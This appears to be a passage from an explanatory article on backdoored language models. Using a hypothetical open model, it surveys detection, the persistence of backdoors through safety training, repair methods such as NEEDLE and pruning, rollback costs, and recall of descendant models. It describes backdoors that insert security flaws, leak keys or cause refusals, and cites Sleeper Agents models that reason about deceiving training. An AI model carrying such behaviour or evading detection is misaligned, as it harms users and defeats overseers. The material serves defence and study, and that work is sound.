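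| Model | Questions about social situations | General chat | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |

ConfGuard barely slowed responses, which took an average of 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it. An earlier method that queries a second model took 13.12 seconds. ConfGuard needs only the probability of each chosen token, so it can also monitor some closed models through their public interfaces.

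The false alarms would be a bigger problem. At the rate for Llama in general chat, a service that gave 10,000 ordinary answers a day would interrupt about 530 of them. If the backdoor were triggered ten times a day, there would be 53 false alarms for each real one. Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms, but if they are too strict, the service misses attacks. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen did worst on the common-sense questions because it had already trained on them or on similar ones. A coding agent might cause many false alarms too, because programs contain long predictable passages such as licence notices.

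Wang and colleagues tested only backdoors that produce a fixed text. A backdoor that wrote a different security flaw into each program would give the model no single response to memorise, so ConfGuard would probably miss it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes monitoring a fine-tuned model for the behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, without using the training data.

### Why more training often fails

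Once the company reports a problem, the maintainers may be unable to train it away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned backdoors into models, and the backdoors survived safety training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. The harmful command that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining also survived clean post-training.

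*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares several ways of repairing two models with 4 billion weights. Each figure is the average attack success rate over six backdoors, apparently with one attempt per prompt.

| Repair method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
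| The same, with the trigger added to each prompt | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Clean fine-tuning works far better against some backdoors than others, which the averages don't show, so success against one is weak evidence that it will work against another. CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to have similar activations, seemed to work on Gemma, but it also reduced the model's performance on standard tests by 14.8% and increased its rate of harmful answers by almost 20 percentage points.

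### Editing out a backdoor with a known trigger

NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues' own method, changes the weights directly without further training. It runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, averages the activations in each case, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction b, roughly the internal signal that accompanies the backdoor. In its simplest form, the edit to a table of weights W is

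W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

where b has length 1. Multiplying both sides by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = 0, so that table can no longer add anything to the signal.

This simple edit also damages the model's safety training, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with those the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, it raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore leaves four refusal directions almost unchanged, which reduced the increase to 5.8 points. On average, the edited models lost less than 1% of their performance on standard tests.

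NEEDLE completely removed the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code. It did worst against backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests, leaving attack success rates of up to 15.5%. In those cases, the signal it had to remove was very similar to the one it had to preserve. NEEDLE might also fail against the backdoors in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that researchers trained to produce the same activations as a clean model, since there would be almost no difference to remove.

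Knowing the trigger also helps with masked diffusion models, which write by filling in hidden words instead of working from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the trigger and then uses it to guide training. It reports that 600 steps of this training cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. Finding the trigger is often the main obstacle to repairing ordinary language models.

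### Repair without the trigger

Pruning removes or weakens selected neurons. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested it on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They first searched for a substitute trigger, a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to harmless ones. The strings they found were mostly gibberish but worked about as often as the real triggers. They then looked for neurons that behaved differently when the string was present and sharply reduced those neurons' weights.

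The average attack success rate over five models and four attacks fell from 65.2% to 2.9% with the substitute triggers, and to 2.5% with the real ones. The repair affected about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their performance. It also worked on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, where the rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. Ordinary safety fine-tuning cut the rate to 3% or less in three of the five smaller models, but left it above 50% in the other two, both Llama models.

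These are the best results for repair without the trigger, but the test was easier than a real case. The researchers accepted a substitute trigger only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original, which a defender without the original couldn't check. The search also assumes that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. Wren's maintainers couldn't use it in this form to find a backdoor that makes the model leave out security checks, because asking for ordinary banking code isn't harmful.

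Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used in its work on detecting backdoored models worked no better than random directions, and no single setting switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better. The team also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers, so a repaired model needs tests of its writing too.

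Removing a backdoor that the defender knows about might also remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors across six models. They removed one at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger had no effect. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched its output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, while training on clean text alone did not. They suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, which might also disable an attacker's.

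Removing other backdoors hardly affected the ones that produced a fixed sentence. The harmful command in Hu and colleagues' agents is also a fixed string, so it might survive too.

A low attack success rate after repair doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A planted backdoor may behave differently, but the TrojAI programme's final report also describes completely removing backdoors as an unsolved problem.

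### When to go back to a clean checkpoint

Repair is reasonable if the maintainers know the trigger, have good reason to think there is only one backdoor, and can test the result. If they can't find the trigger, or if the attacker controlled the weights and could have planted several backdoors, they should return to a version from before the attack. For the stranger's fine-tuned model, that means going back to their own Wren and losing only the improvement in Breton.

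If the poison was in Wren's own training data, they have to retrain, and the cost depends on how early the poison entered. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so pretraining Wren's seven billion weights on two trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The table assumes processors that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and cost $2 an hour.

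| Where the poison entered | Training to repeat | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 500 million tokens | 15 | $30 |
| Last tenth of pretraining | 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuning | 5,800 | $12,000 |
| Start of pretraining | Two trillion tokens, then fine-tuning | 58,000 | $117,000 |

Staff time, failed runs and new tests would add to these costs. By comparison, Bouger and colleagues' repair used about 84 million tokens, which would cost around $5 for a model of Wren's size. A volunteer project could afford to repeat its fine-tuning but might never raise the money for a second pretraining run, so a repair is tempting even if it may not work.

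The maintainers also need to choose the right checkpoint to restart from. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked much less often straight after pretraining than after fine-tuning, so an early checkpoint can pass a test and still contain a backdoor. It is safer to use the training records to find the last checkpoint before the first suspect document. When they resume training from there, they must leave out the poisoned documents, or they will plant the backdoor again. If they can't identify those documents, they may have to drop everything from the same source.

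### Finding a bad model's descendants

Now suppose the poison was in Wren's pretraining data and someone discovers the backdoor six months after release. The maintainers can ask the hub to block downloads, much as a package registry quarantines a project. They should leave a page online with the reason for the withdrawal and the hashes of the affected files. If the page disappeared, users might look for Wren elsewhere and never see the warning.

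The next step is to find the models that others built from Wren. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 known descendants over five generations, but if one developer doesn't name the parent model, their model and all its descendants can be missed. If each developer had an 80% chance of naming the parent, someone following the links would find 80% of the first generation but only 33% of the fifth (0.8⁵).

Each kind of descendant needs a different search:

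- **Exact copies** have the same hash as the original, so other hubs can find them automatically if someone sends them the list.
- **Compressed copies** have new hashes but probably still contain the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, compressing models to 4 bits only reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 52.3%.
- **Fine-tuned and edited models** also have new hashes. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. All of them have different weights from the originals.
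- **Merged models** contain only part of Wren, so the backdoor may be weaker or absent. Someone has to test each one.
- **Models trained on Wren's answers** may contain none of its weights but can still inherit its unwanted traits, as Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters*.

A hub could find many unlabelled fine-tunes by comparing weights, because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. A SafeTensors file lists where each table of weights begins, so a program could fetch one small table from every model with Wren's design instead of reading whole files. Fetching one megabyte from each of the hub's 3.27 million repositories would take about 3.3 terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. Comparing weights would not find models that were trained on Wren's answers but not built from its weights.

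### Warning users and revoking signatures

The maintainers have no list of Wren's users. They can write to the makers of models known to be built from Wren and post notices, but someone who copied the model to a laptop may never look at the hub again. Programs that load models could first check a public list of hashes of withdrawn models. This would reach more people, though not those who work offline or use a modified copy.

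Publishing the trigger would let everyone test their copies and repair them with a method like NEEDLE, but it would also let anyone exploit the copies still in use. The maintainers could tell the hubs and the makers of the most popular descendants first, wait a few days, and then tell everyone. Waiting much longer would be hard to justify, because the original attacker already knows the trigger and users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

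Users cannot reliably block the trigger in the meantime, because fragments of it can also activate the backdoor. Li and colleagues tried fragments of three triggers on a backdoored Llama model, with one attempt at each of 50 harmful requests. The fragments worked 30% to 70% of the time, compared with 66% to 70% for the full triggers.

Even after Wren's maintainers withdraw the bad release, its signature still correctly shows that they published it. If they revoked the signing key, software might reject their good releases too. Unless someone stole the key, a signed list of withdrawn versions is more precise, but it helps only if the user's software checks the list as well as the signature.

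### Why replacing the original isn't enough

Software is easier to recall because programs often load shared components instead of containing copies of them. When a Linux distribution replaces a bad version of the xz library with a good one, programs that load the library use the good version the next time they start, without any work by their developers. Some programs include their own copies of a library, and each copy needs a separate fix.

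A fine-tuned model is more like those programs, because it contains the whole of its parent in altered form. Replacing Wren on the hub would not change the weights of its descendants. Compressed copies are the easiest to fix, since anyone can compress the new Wren with the same settings. The maker of an adapter can attach it to the new version and test whether it still works. The adapter may work if the maintainers repaired Wren with a small edit, but probably won't if they pretrained it again from scratch. The makers of full fine-tunes would have to repeat their training, and some will have lost the data or moved on to other projects.

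In the Granite family, IBM could have replaced the compressed copies of its own model itself. But all the later generations descend from two fine-tunes, and if the makers of those had stopped answering messages, someone further down would have had to redo the fine-tuning to get a corrected parent.

Withdrawing a dataset leaves the same problem. The hub can delete the Breton questions, but a hash will identify only exact copies of the file, not copies that someone has translated, shortened or mixed into a larger collection. The maintainers can then warn only those people who recorded where their training data came from.
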